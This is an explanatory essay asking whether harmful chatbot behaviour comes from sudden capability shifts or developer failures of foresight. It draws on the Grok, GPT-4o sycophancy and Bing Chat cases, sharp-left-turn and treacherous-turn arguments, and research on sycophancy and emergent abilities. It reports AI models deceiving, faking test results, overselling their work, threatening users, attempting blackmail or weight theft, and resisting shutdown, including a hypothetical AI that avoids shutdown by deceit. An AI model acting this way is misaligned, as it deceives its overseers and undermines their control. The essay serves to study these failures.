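# Harmful Chatbot Behaviour: Sudden Capability Shift or Failure of Foresight?

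## What the dispute is about

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. Most current ones run on large language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Occasionally a public chatbot starts to threaten its users, encourage their delusions or post hateful messages, and people who follow the field disagree about why. Some think the system's abilities have outgrown its training in good behaviour, while others think the company did not consider carefully enough what its product would do.

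On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler, Engadget reported in *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. At one point it called itself "MechaHitler".

Rival explanations appeared within days. xAI blamed an update to code that feeds the bot and called the fault "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement quoted in *xAI apologizes for Grok's 'horrific behavior'*. Musk blamed the model itself. In a post that same weekend, reproduced in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*, he wrote that he had spent hours adjusting Grok's instructions but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Researchers at rival laboratories reportedly blamed the company and called its culture "reckless",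 according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* (2025).

The AI researchers Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky offer a more alarming reading on the website for their book. The page *Aren’t developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?* lists cases in which chatbots, including Grok, fed users' delusions, and presents them as what one should expect if AI systems have "alien drives". The page's argument is about delusions, not the Hitler posts, but people offer this kind of explanation for both.

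These accounts can all be partly true. A bad instruction can bring out behaviour the model learned in training, and a careless company is more likely to let that behaviour reach the public. The dispute is over which fault was mainly responsible, and that depends on how a chatbot is trained from raw text and released to users.

### How a chatbot is made and released

Developers begin by collecting and filtering text. In pre-training, the model then makes predictions on billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's connections to reduce its errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a recipe, a legal brief or a thread from a neo-Nazi forum,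 depending on the text it is given. When Musk complains about "garbage", he is blaming the text the model was trained on at this stage.

Fine-tuning turns the base model into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. The company first trains the base model on a broad set of ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then has the model write several answers to a prompt, scores them, and updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from people or from a second model trained to imitate people's preferences.

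The scores combine several signals: whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and so on. In simplified form the total score for an answer *y* to a prompt *x* is a weighted sum,

$$R(x,y) = w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y) + \dots + w_n r_n(x,y),$$

where each *r* is one signal and each *w* is its weight. Some invented numbers show why the weights matter. Suppose a frank answer gets 1.0 from an accuracy signal and 0.2 from a signal based on users' approval, while a flattering answer gets 0.0 and 1.0. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval, frankness wins by 0.84 to 0.20. Shift the weights to 0.4 and 0.6, and flattery wins by 0.60 to 0.52. The model can do exactly what it could do before, and training now pushes it the other way.

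Commentators have also blamed fine-tuning for the behaviour of Bing Chat, the search chatbot that Microsoft released in February 2023, which declared its love to some users and quarrelled with others. They give opposite reasons, both inferred from the outside. Digital Watch's *Not just bugs*, a survey of chatbot failures, suggests that reinforcement learning interacted badly with long, open-ended conversations. The essayist Gwern Branwen guessed that Bing Chat had never had OpenAI's RLHF at all, because OpenAI would not share the user feedback and other expensive data behind it, and that Microsoft rushed the release to reach the market before Google. The software developer Simon Willison shared Branwen's guess and wrote that it matched some of his own suspicions.

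To turn a trained model into a product, the developer connects it to a chat window, web search, filters and other software, and usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The developer can change these in hours without further training. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, xAI found that Grok's failure came from an outdated instruction that had slipped into the system prompt and led the bot to mirror the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones.

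xAI's explanation is convenient for the company, which was releasing a new model, Grok 4, at about the same time, and it is hard to reconcile with Musk's own remark. The timing does support it. Maginative reports that the update went out at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and that the episode lasted 16 hours. A change of instructions can start and stop that abruptly, but so can swapping one finished model for another. Even on xAI's account, the instruction only told the bot to match its surroundings, so the bot could already write convincing Nazi propaganda.

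Before a release the developer tests. OpenAI's routine, as the company described it in May 2025, had several parts:

- "offline" evaluations, which run fixed sets of questions on the model without involving users;
- hands-on sessions with experienced staff, known inside the company as "vibe checks";
- safety evaluations, with attempts by internal and external testers to provoke bad behaviour in the more advanced or riskier releases;
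- an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's.

The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, so a chatbot that flatters a lonely user who means no harm would pass them. A critic in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* blames this testing and says OpenAI habitually tests for particular failures and not "for worrisome things in general". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a wider "evaluation gap", meaning that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world.

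Developers also keep changing a chatbot after its release. They watch how people use it, gather ratings and update it, often without telling anyone. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas, sent the same test conversations to the same access point for the same model two months apart and found a complete reversal in behaviour. A chatbot that suddenly turns harmful may therefore be running a new model, the old model with new training, or the old model with added instructions, and users see the same name in each case.

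### Four questions that get run together

People who argue about these failures tend to treat one question as if it were the whole matter. There are at least four.

- Did capability jump? Capability is what a model is able to do, as distinct from what it tends to do.
- Was the behaviour foreseeable? Could a competent developer have predicted it with the knowledge of the time?
- Did the developers foresee it? A foreseeable failure may still have occurred to nobody in the building.
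- Did they act on what they foresaw, by testing for it, delaying the release or limiting it?

An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows how widely the answers can differ. OpenAI released a new version of its model GPT-4o that was markedly sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with users at the expense of truth or their own good. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began to withdraw it three days after completing the release.

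OpenAI's account does not suggest a leap in ability. The company had changed how it trained an existing model, including by adding a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes the changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. At least the general kind of failure was foreseeable, since users' ratings can favour agreeable answers and OpenAI's own published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy.

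It is harder to say whether OpenAI foresaw the failure, because staff had foreseen the type of problem but had only a vague sense of this instance. They had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but nobody explicitly flagged it when they tried out this version by hand. Some testers disliked the change in tone and style, and some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. Despite those earlier discussions, the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it overrode its uneasy testers because the A/B results looked good, which it has since called "the wrong call". These admissions deserve more trust than xAI's statement that its model was not to blame, because a company has little to gain from inventing them.

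The difference between type and instance also matters for foreseeability. Almost anyone could have predicted in 2025 that some chatbot on a social network would eventually post something vile, but it would have been much harder to predict that one outdated instruction would lead Grok to praise Hitler on a given Tuesday. One person can call the incident "obviously foreseeable" and another can call it "impossible to predict", and both can be right if the first means the type and the second means the instance.

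### Four positions

Most of what people say about harmful chatbots falls under one of four positions, and each gives its own set of answers.

| Position | Did capability jump? | Was it foreseeable? | Did developers foresee it? | Did they act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability shift | Yes, and this is the cause | In outline, though tests on weaker models mislead | Mostly not | They relied on training that no longer held |
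| Naive developers | Not necessarily | Yes | No | They saw nothing to act on |
| Unknowable before release | Not necessarily | Not in useful detail | No | They could only watch and correct |
| Known and shipped anyway | Not necessarily | Yes | Yes | No, or too little |

Only the capability-shift position depends on a particular answer to the first question. If a chatbot turned harmful while its abilities stayed the same, that would be evidence against it. The other three positions are compatible with a jump in ability, because a developer can fail to anticipate the effects of a stronger model just as easily as those of a badly worded instruction.

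Those who think a system's behaviour can't be known before release usually favour iterative deployment, which means releasing the system in stages and correcting it based on what users reveal. OpenAI leans this way when it writes "We can’t predict every issue" and adds that real-world use helps it spot the subtler ones. Critics can answer that the same document records a known risk, a missing test and uneasy testers. Because the document contains material supporting three of the four positions, a single quotation from it can't settle the dispute.

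Whether developers were naive or knowingly released a flawed product depends on what they knew, and outsiders seldom have evidence of that. Digital Watch concludes that chatbot failures come more from human design choices, poor data and missing safeguards than from anything like machine consciousness, which is consistent with either explanation. The accusation of recklessness at xAI is also consistent with both, and it came from researchers at competing companies.

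### The sharp left turn and the treacherous turn

The best-known phrase for the capability-shift position, the "sharp left turn", comes from Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, who set out the idea in 2022. He hypothesised that at some point an AI's abilities will begin to work well far beyond anything in its training, but its alignment (the match between its behaviour and aims and what its developers intended) will not extend that far. On this view, the good behaviour people had seen until then would have been shallow.

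*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, credits the older idea of a treacherous turn to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a treacherous turn, an AI cooperates while it is weak and pursues its own values once it is too strong for anyone to stop. In a companion entry, also titled *Treacherous Turn*, the contributor plex adds that the system had only been pretending to be aligned.

A treacherous turn and a sharp left turn could look alike from the outside, since in both an AI behaves well at first and badly later. They differ in why it first behaves well. An AI heading for a treacherous turn has aims of its own, knows that it is weak and behaves well as a strategy, so its developers' tests fail because it is hiding something. A sharp left turn needs no earlier concealment, because the tests covered only familiar situations and the system then moved beyond them. A sharp left turn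 can also lead to a treacherous one, since Soares expects that a system which has taken it may begin to deceive its operators if deception is useful to it.

Even people who follow the subject closely confuse the sharp left turn with the treacherous turn. In March 2023, a few weeks after Bing Chat's release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued against giving an AI great power merely because it had been helpful so far. He wrote that power corrupts even people who seemed decent without it, and that the sharp left turn is "the logical and correct strategy of a wide variety of entities" and "we see it all the time". A reader replied that he meant the treacherous turn, because a sharp left turn "isn't a strategy". According to the reader, a sharp left turn happens when an AI that is aligned in some of the domains it trained on is then capable but not aligned in new ones.

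The reader was right that someone who behaves well until he holds power is a model of the treacherous turn, and history offers plenty of examples. But Mowshowitz was not describing chatbots in that passage. Elsewhere in the same post he explained Bing Chat's hostility differently, saying the model had learned to play a helpful character and could slip with little provocation into playing its opposite. His phrase "all the time" is therefore not evidence that chatbots keep taking sharp left turns.

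Other people stretch the phrase in different ways. In a discussion under *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a long review of the debate, one participant emphasises speed, picturing "something getting out of control overnight", while another calls today's large language models "pre-sharp-left-turn". Applied to chatbots, "left turn" often means only that a product behaved well one week and badly the next, which could result from a typing error in a system prompt.

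The term "sharp left turn" is more useful in Soares's own sense, which the LessWrong glossary entry *Sharp Left Turn* also follows. In this sense, a system's abilities must spread well beyond its training while its alignment fails to spread with them. A sudden change in conduct is not enough, nor is a model that is somewhat stronger and worse behaved than its predecessor. The latter is a capability shift, which a chatbot might well show without coming close to what Soares describes. He was thinking of a system that masters physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less on its own. Before that point, he expects AI systems to score increasingly well on measures of alignment, giving their makers a false sense of security.

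## The case for a capability shift

Soares expects good results on alignment tests to mislead people. He bases this on a longer argument about what training does and does not instil in an AI. He was writing about AI in general, not a particular chatbot. People who blame a chatbot's behaviour on its growing abilities borrow parts of his argument, some of which apply to chatbots better than others.

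### Soares's argument

Soares starts from his forecast of an AI that generalises, meaning that it can handle situations unlike those in its training. He doubts that it will need explicit training even for its most skilled feats, and points out that humans reached the Moon without natural selection having favoured the better rocket engineers over generations.

He supports the claim that good behaviour will fail at the same moment mainly by analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favours whatever raises an animal's inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that it passes on, directly and through its relatives. If evolution is a kind of training, fitness is the score. Our ancestors scored well without any notion of fitness, because they ate when they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Their descendants eventually learned enough to pursue fitness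 on purpose. Instead, they invented condoms and went on eating for pleasure, so the drives that had raised fitness under the old conditions no longer matched it.

The analogy doesn't explain why skill should carry over to new conditions when aims don't. Soares's explanation is that capability has an "attractor well", a state that systems move towards from many starting points, as marbles roll to the bottom of a bowl. Very different kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, because the same simple logic underlies them all. But the well has a "free parameter", the goal the system uses its skill for. Skill at planning can serve any goal, and Soares sees no comparable well that would pull the system's aims towards the ones its makers wanted.

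Yudkowsky made the same point in terms of feedback in a 2022 passage quoted in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*. When an AI has a wrong belief, "reality hits back" at its predictions and training corrects the belief. No such feedback corrects an aim that matched the intended one on the test cases but differs elsewhere.

Soares adds that a system's growing skill will damage its good behaviour as well as outpace it. Suppose developers train a system to let them switch it off. Good reasoning about almost any goal will lead to the conclusion that the system can't achieve it once switched off, which conflicts with the trained habit. He expects the reasoning to override the habit, much as people stop making their old mistakes in sums once they work out arithmetic properly.

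He illustrates this with an invented laboratory called OpenMind. Its staff put their AI systems through many video games and simulated environments, and find that simple training is enough to make them pursue objectives described in plain English. They train the systems to let certain characters remove them from a game, as a stand-in for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as a stand-in for restraint. They also train them to answer moral dilemmas correctly. All of this works, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system takes the sharp left turn. It still does not talk itself into believing that bad situations are unlikely, because its training against this taught it to be accurate. But its training to accept shutdown stops working, and it starts wanting to avoid shutdown, by deceit if necessary.

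None of this requires an AI to redesign itself. Humans overtook the other animals without rewiring their own brains, and Soares has in mind the kind of general intelligence that people have and chimpanzees lack. Some people tell him that a larger organisation would own a slightly weaker version first, so no single system could take control of the future. He replies that the arrival of humans caused a sharp change in the historical record, and that with machines people now far outdo other animals on measures such as airspeed and cargo capacity. He knows the usual objections, including that natural selection is an unintelligent optimiser and that culture may have made the difference, but he declines to argue further. This leaves a gap in his case, because his most serious critic relies on those objections.

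Soares also considers whether the hypothesis could ever be proved wrong. He says in advance that a language model's success at answering moral questions is not much evidence either way. A real technical understanding of intelligence or systems that passed certain thresholds of ability without the predicted turn could change his mind, although he can't specify the thresholds. He calls it inconvenient that people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. The hypothesis may still be true, but it does little to explain why a particular product misbehaved when it did.

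### Whether chatbots fit

None of the familiar chatbot failures fits Soares's description. Nothing suggests that the version of GPT-4o that flattered users had mastered bioengineering, and OpenAI could simply withdraw it, which a system that fit his description would try to prevent.

The timing of the failures also doesn't fit Soares's story. OpenMind's systems look well behaved until the capability shift, and the danger is that nobody has reason to worry before then. A chatbot that praises Hitler in public gives nobody a false sense of security. This doesn't refute Soares, who never predicted that systems would behave perfectly before the shift, but it makes public scandals poor evidence for his view.

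People who blame a capability shift for a chatbot's conduct need a weaker claim. Stronger models can misbehave in ways that their predecessors could not, and the training that prevented misbehaviour in the predecessors doesn't always cover the new ways. A model can't tailor flattery to a user until it can work out what the user believes, and developers have little reason to train against rigging software tests until a model can rig them. This claim doesn't depend on mastery of physics, and researchers can test it by comparing weaker models with stronger ones.

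### Does misbehaviour grow with ability?

Ethan Perez and colleagues ran an early test in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), using language models to generate the questions instead of writing them by hand. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they found that larger models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. Bigger models usually do better on tests, so the weaker claim predicts a fault that grows with size.

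Honesty seems to follow a similar pattern. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates what a model believes from what it says under pressure, so that an honest mistake doesn't count as a lie. It compared 27 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen, Claude and DeepSeek families by the computation used to train them, using a rank correlation, which is 100% when two orderings match exactly and −100% when one reverses the other. Computation correlated with factual accuracy at 87.3% and with honesty at −59.9%, so models trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest. But the models also differ in age, maker and fine-tuning, any of which could account for part of the pattern.

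*Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) offers an explanation for why a stronger model might give in more readily, based on mathematics problems that come with a wrong hint. On hard problems GPT-3.5, an old and weak model, never followed the hint, while stronger models sometimes did. But GPT-3.5 followed the hint 24–32% of the time on easier problems, so it apparently resisted on the hard ones only because it couldn't construct a plausible route to the wrong answer. When a stronger model failed, it worked out the correct answer, noted that the hint was wrong, and gave the hint's answer anyway. There were only eight such failures, too few to support a general law, but they show how a fault can go unseen until a model is strong enough to commit it.

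Other comparisons are harder to interpret. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave way to false pressure in 18.0% of cases, compared with 13.0% for its GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 already agreed so often without pressure that pressure could do little to increase its agreement. Its lower rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it was less sycophantic.

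The clearest evidence against a simple upward trend comes from Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*. They put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 models from four families, first alone and then with a user's opinion attached, either right or wrong. Their sycophancy rate counts only the questions that a model answered correctly when left alone:

$$\text{sycophancy rate} = \frac{\text{correct answers abandoned for the user's wrong one}}{\text{all answers that were correct without an opinion}}$$

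The user's opinion influenced every model, and every model did worse when the user was wrong. The wording mattered a good deal. When the user wrote "we think the answer is X", as though the model had already agreed, and X was wrong, average accuracy fell by 0.29 from the baseline, to 0.28. Yet larger models had lower sycophancy rates, the reverse of the older result. The kind of question may explain the difference. Seo and colleagues used questions with one checkable answer, which a large model is more likely to know firmly. They say most earlier work used matters of opinion, where knowledge gives a model less reason to resist the user's view.

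Greater size can also make models less safe in one family and safer in another. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) gave AI agents performance targets that they could meet by breaking a rule. It compared smaller and larger models within two families, assuming that training methods within each family were similar. In some cases the small model behaved safely and the large one gamed the target. In others the large model recognised where the shortcut would lead, refused to take it and reported that it had missed the target. The paper concludes that "scale does not have a fixed safety direction", and that extra ability strengthens whichever consideration already dominates the model's plan. The first pattern is close to a small-scale version of Soares's hypothesis, and the second is close to what his critics expect.

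Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what kind of failure to expect from stronger models. A model that pursues the wrong goal should err in the same direction every time, while a muddled one should err differently on each attempt. They therefore put questions to models at least 30 times each in most experiments and split the errors in two:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

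Bias is the consistent part of a model's error, and variance is the scattered part. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model gives the same wrong answer 30 times, and it approaches 1 as variance accounts for all the error. The longer models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became, on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions alike. Model size had a mixed effect. In one family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was less clear. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

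This is evidence against the most dramatic reading of Soares, but it isn't decisive. Incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise even while a model makes fewer errors, both consistent and inconsistent. A small consistent error could also still do great harm in a powerful system.

For the safety questions, Hägele and colleagues used the part of Perez's collection on the risks of advanced AI. In one of their examples, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response to a question about disconnection on nearly every attempt. When a chatbot writes that it would rather not be switched off, or gives a more reassuring answer, it is writing a line for the assistant character it was trained to play. The answer doesn't show whether the chatbot would act to protect itself.

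Together, the tests suggest that greater ability makes new misbehaviour possible, but not that it makes misbehaviour more common in general. A developer therefore can't assume that a stronger model will behave worse than a weaker one, or that it will behave at least as well.

### The "alien drives" reading

Ability alone doesn't explain why a model would use a new skill badly. Soares and Yudkowsky offer an explanation on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they contrast an AI that deeply wants to be helpful with one whose stranger drives happen to line up with helpfulness under typical conditions. The two behave alike in ordinary conversations, so one has to look at unusual and high-pressure situations to tell them apart. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that the models look alien in those situations.

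Their cases go well beyond flattery and the Grok affair:

- An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 lied about its goals, forged legal documents and tried to write self-propagating malware.
- In an invented scenario that Anthropic built, nine out of ten models chose, or at least acted out choosing, to kill a human to avoid an update.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet faked results on programming tests. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then cheated again in places that were harder to spot.
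- Bing Chat threatened to kill a user.

Soares and Yudkowsky's most interesting argument concerns users whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged. When asked in the abstract, ChatGPT answers that feeding someone's psychosis is harmful and wrong, yet it does so anyway, so ignorance of right and wrong can't be the whole explanation. The model may lose access to that knowledge six hours into a conversation, or it may pursue something else, such as a particular kind of user satisfaction or an upbeat rhythm in the replies. Soares and Yudkowsky think a mixture of factors too peculiar to guess at is more likely, but they concede that they are speculating.

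Some of their evidence is weaker than it appears in the list. In one case users formed a cult around a chatbot, but according to the site's own notes, someone had instructed the bot to blur the line between reality and fiction. The worst reports about Claude Opus 4 concern an early version under instructions that invited scheming. Anthropic considered the released version roughly in line with other models on the market. Claude also appears often partly because Anthropic runs experiments of this kind and its competitors hardly do, according to the site. The number of incidents therefore depends on which companies look for them as well as on how models behave.

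One detail in those notes does support a capability shift. Anthropic wrote that extreme actions, such as blackmail or attempts by the model to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the network), were rare and hard to provoke in the released Claude Opus 4 but more common than in earlier models. This pattern would be expected if the weaker claim were true, but different training, rather than greater ability, could also explain the increase.

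The "alien drives" reading doesn't require a leap in ability. GPT-4o's flattery could be described as a drive towards user approval that changed rewards had strengthened, which would make the reading compatible with OpenAI's own account. The reading lends support to the part of Soares's argument about shallow alignment, but neither supports nor weakens the part about sudden capability. Soares and Yudkowsky also warn that lessons from language models may not transfer to superintelligence, since new methods could produce AIs that are little like current ones.

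### Can abilities appear suddenly?

A developer would have most trouble preparing for a capability shift if abilities arrived without warning. In 2022 there seemed to be good evidence that they did. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from the smaller models. (The phrase has nothing to do with "emergent misalignment", a name for broadly harmful behaviour after fine-tuning on narrow bad examples.)

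On a graph, an emergent ability looks like a long flat line followed by a steep climb. GPT-3 models could barely do three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters, or weights, when their performance rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at 68 billion.

In another case, experts misjudged what a larger model could do. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of understanding word meaning. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the reason. Google later trained a 540-billion-parameter model of broadly the same type, which scored well above chance.

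Wei and colleagues already suspected that scoring caused some of these jumps. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, a model can improve for a long time before its score rises. They checked six tasks with a finer measure and found that small models were improving while their scores stayed near chance. But they doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which don't require long answers.

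A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the suspicion into a theory. Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose the chance *p* of getting one token right rises smoothly as a model grows. If the tokens are independent, the chance of getting a whole answer of *L* tokens right is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^L,$$

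while the expected number of wrong tokens is only *L*(1 − *p*). For an answer of ten tokens, the two measures give very different impressions of the same progress:

| Chance of getting one token right | Chance of a perfect ten-token answer | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

The share of perfect answers stays near zero at first and then rises sharply, while the number of wrong tokens falls steadily. The formula assumes that tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge isn't true of real answers, but it reproduces the shape of the published curves.

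They then tested the theory on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of wrong digits, the improvement was smooth instead of sudden. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, the small models scored slightly above chance rather than zero. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from which many of the reported jumps came, over 92% of the jumps appeared under just two scoring rules. One requires an exact match. The other gives full marks on a multiple-choice question if the model assigns the right option the highest probability, however small the margin, which answers Wei's point about classification. They also produced artificial "emergent abilities" in image-processing networks just by choosing a harsh enough measure.

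The debate didn't end there. Quanta Magazine (2024) reported other scientists' view that the work does not fully dispel the notion of emergence, and several later studies found jumps that survive a change of measure:

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models during training on two broad sets of exam questions. Performance took off once a model's average error at predicting text fell below a certain level, and it did so under continuous measures as well as strict ones.
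- *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a network can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. No choice of scoring can remove that threshold.
- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared training runs that differed only in their random starting point. On an addition task the results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure.

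In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) surveyed the dispute and found that better measures smooth out some of the jumps, but that real discontinuities remain. They also think both sides have put too much weight on the shape of test curves. They consider the convincing sign of emergence to be a compact mechanism inside the network that explains the new ability, and researchers have yet to check most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list for one.

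The mirage argument also applies to harmful chatbot behaviour. If a harmful act needed ten steps to go right in succession, users would see it appear almost suddenly as a model improved, just as the column of perfect answers does. A developer who had tracked the success rate of single steps would have expected it. An apparent jump therefore doesn't by itself excuse a failure to foresee the harm, although the studies with a true threshold suggest that careful measurement won't always give a warning. All this work concerns what models can do, and it doesn't show that hostility or flattery appears suddenly at a certain model size.

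### Pope's objection to the evolution analogy

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, accepts that humans rapidly pulled ahead of other animals but argues that the cause has no counterpart in AI development. Nearly everything an animal's brain learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Pope estimates that a brain making two adjustments a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion of them in the time evolution takes one step. Once humans could pass on through culture even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, cultural progress ran about 100,000 times faster than evolution. Humans pulled ahead because they stopped losing so much of what they learned, not because individual brains suddenly improved.

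AI developers don't waste learning on that scale. They spend most of their computation on training one large model, so there is no billion-fold reserve of lost learning to recover. Pope says they could repeat evolution's experience only through an obviously reckless design. They would have to build a learner inside their learner, leave human values out of its objective, give it billions of times more optimising power than the outer process, and never supervise it.

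He rejects the condom example on similar grounds. Modern people's brains learned in the modern world, not in the ancestral environment, so they are a new training run on new data. Their behaviour is therefore little evidence of how a finished model will behave in unfamiliar situations.

Pope still thinks rapid progress is possible, through AIs that do AI research or that gather and refine their own training data. He expects alignment to survive the first route mostly intact. He lists eight alignment techniques, including RLHF, and eleven recent capability advances, and expects no catastrophic conflict between any technique and any advance, only problems that ordinary engineering can fix. He urges people to test this by combining techniques and measuring the damage. He considers the second route riskier, because a model gets its values far more from its data than from its design.

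The GPT-4o episode fits that last point rather well, since it involved changed rewards and no new kind of network. It also shows that a problem that ordinary engineering can address can still reach a public release.

In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes answers Pope by rebuilding the argument without the evolution analogy. He says Pope's account of culture covers only how people generate and pass on ideas, while progress also requires someone to select the good ideas and keep building on them without limit. In place of evolution, Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to spread their genes. She gives them sensible drives, tests them in the Africa of the time, leaves, and returns today to find ice cream, video games and birth control. Her tests were sound, but humans later invented options that hadn't existed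 when she ran them. An AI that makes its own discoveries could likewise create options that its developers' tests didn't cover.

### Millidge's objection and Byrnes's compromise

*Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*, a 2024 essay by Beren Millidge, reverses Soares's slogan. Byrnes, who also attributes the argument to Pope, summarises it as the claim that knowing what you want is usually much easier than knowing how to get it. For example, Byrnes is firmly against a super-plague even though he can't build one. If people can pass on their preferences to an AI at all, they can include preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do. The AI will then have guidance about actions well beyond its abilities, and it can ask when it is unsure.

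The reply to Millidge is that an AI may understand a preference without having it. ChatGPT's treatment of deluded users supports this reply, because the model could state the right preference and still acted against it. Byrnes has a related worry, that an AI's motive to obey may not survive once the AI has repeatedly changed its ideas and its options.

Byrnes thinks the two sides are partly picturing different systems. As long as people check an AI's work at nearly every step, they can give feedback on each new option, and alignment can keep pace. He believes many optimists picture this arrangement because it is how people use current models. If an AI generates ideas, judges them and builds on them by itself for a long time, nobody updates its instructions along the way, and Soares's worry applies again. A reader objected that ability grows slowly with computing power, which leaves developers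 time to adjust. Byrnes answered that human brains have barely changed in 100,000 years, while people have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons.

Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, because he expects people to build the autonomous kind. In 2025, he believed that the turn had not happened, so the models on the market couldn't settle the argument. He noted that no AI had yet proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself, and AI systems have since proved several. His argument allows for this, since software can check a proof with perfect reliability and nothing comparable exists for moral philosophy or business strategy. On his account, an ordinary chatbot remains near the supervised end of the range because it can build on its ideas within a conversation but doesn't permanently revise what it knows.

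### The conduct of current models

A more recent objection is based on the models people now use. Developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning and the models have become much more capable, but on the whole they have also become better at doing what their developers intend. Their written reasoning doesn't show them plotting to take over, and some of the best-known lapses come from test scenarios that practically encourage the model to break a rule. If alignment tended to fail as capability grew, there should be more evidence of it by now. On this view, developers can learn from the public disasters to build better models, as engineers learn from collapsed bridges.

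Soares predicted steadily better results before the turn, so if the turn is still to come, years of good conduct are weak evidence against his hypothesis. By the same reasoning, a week of bad conduct from Grok is weak evidence for it.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) disputes that recent models behave well. It mainly covers Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and reports that the models often oversold their work, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and cheated on very hard tasks without making this clear. When asked directly whether it had followed all its instructions, a model typically admitted that it hadn't. The article reports no sign of a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage. It blames training that rewarded work for looking good on tasks where quality is hard to check, a cause similar to that of GPT-4o's flattery.

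This account comes from one experienced user, who says he uses AI on unusually difficult jobs with little supervision. He thought it about 70% likely that the specific problems he described would shrink greatly within a year. But he expects similar problems to persist wherever even experts struggle to check the work. He finds misbehaviour most common when he pushes a model close to the limit of its abilities. If he is right, developers can fix the known faults in one model and still find similar ones in its successor, on harder tasks that the earlier model could not have attempted.

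## The case that developers should have known

If each new model can have faults that its predecessor never showed, a developer can expect faults of some kind. People who blame the developers therefore argue that a company should think about what the public will do with a chatbot before releasing it. The classic example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016 and withdrew within a day.

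### Tay's day on Twitter

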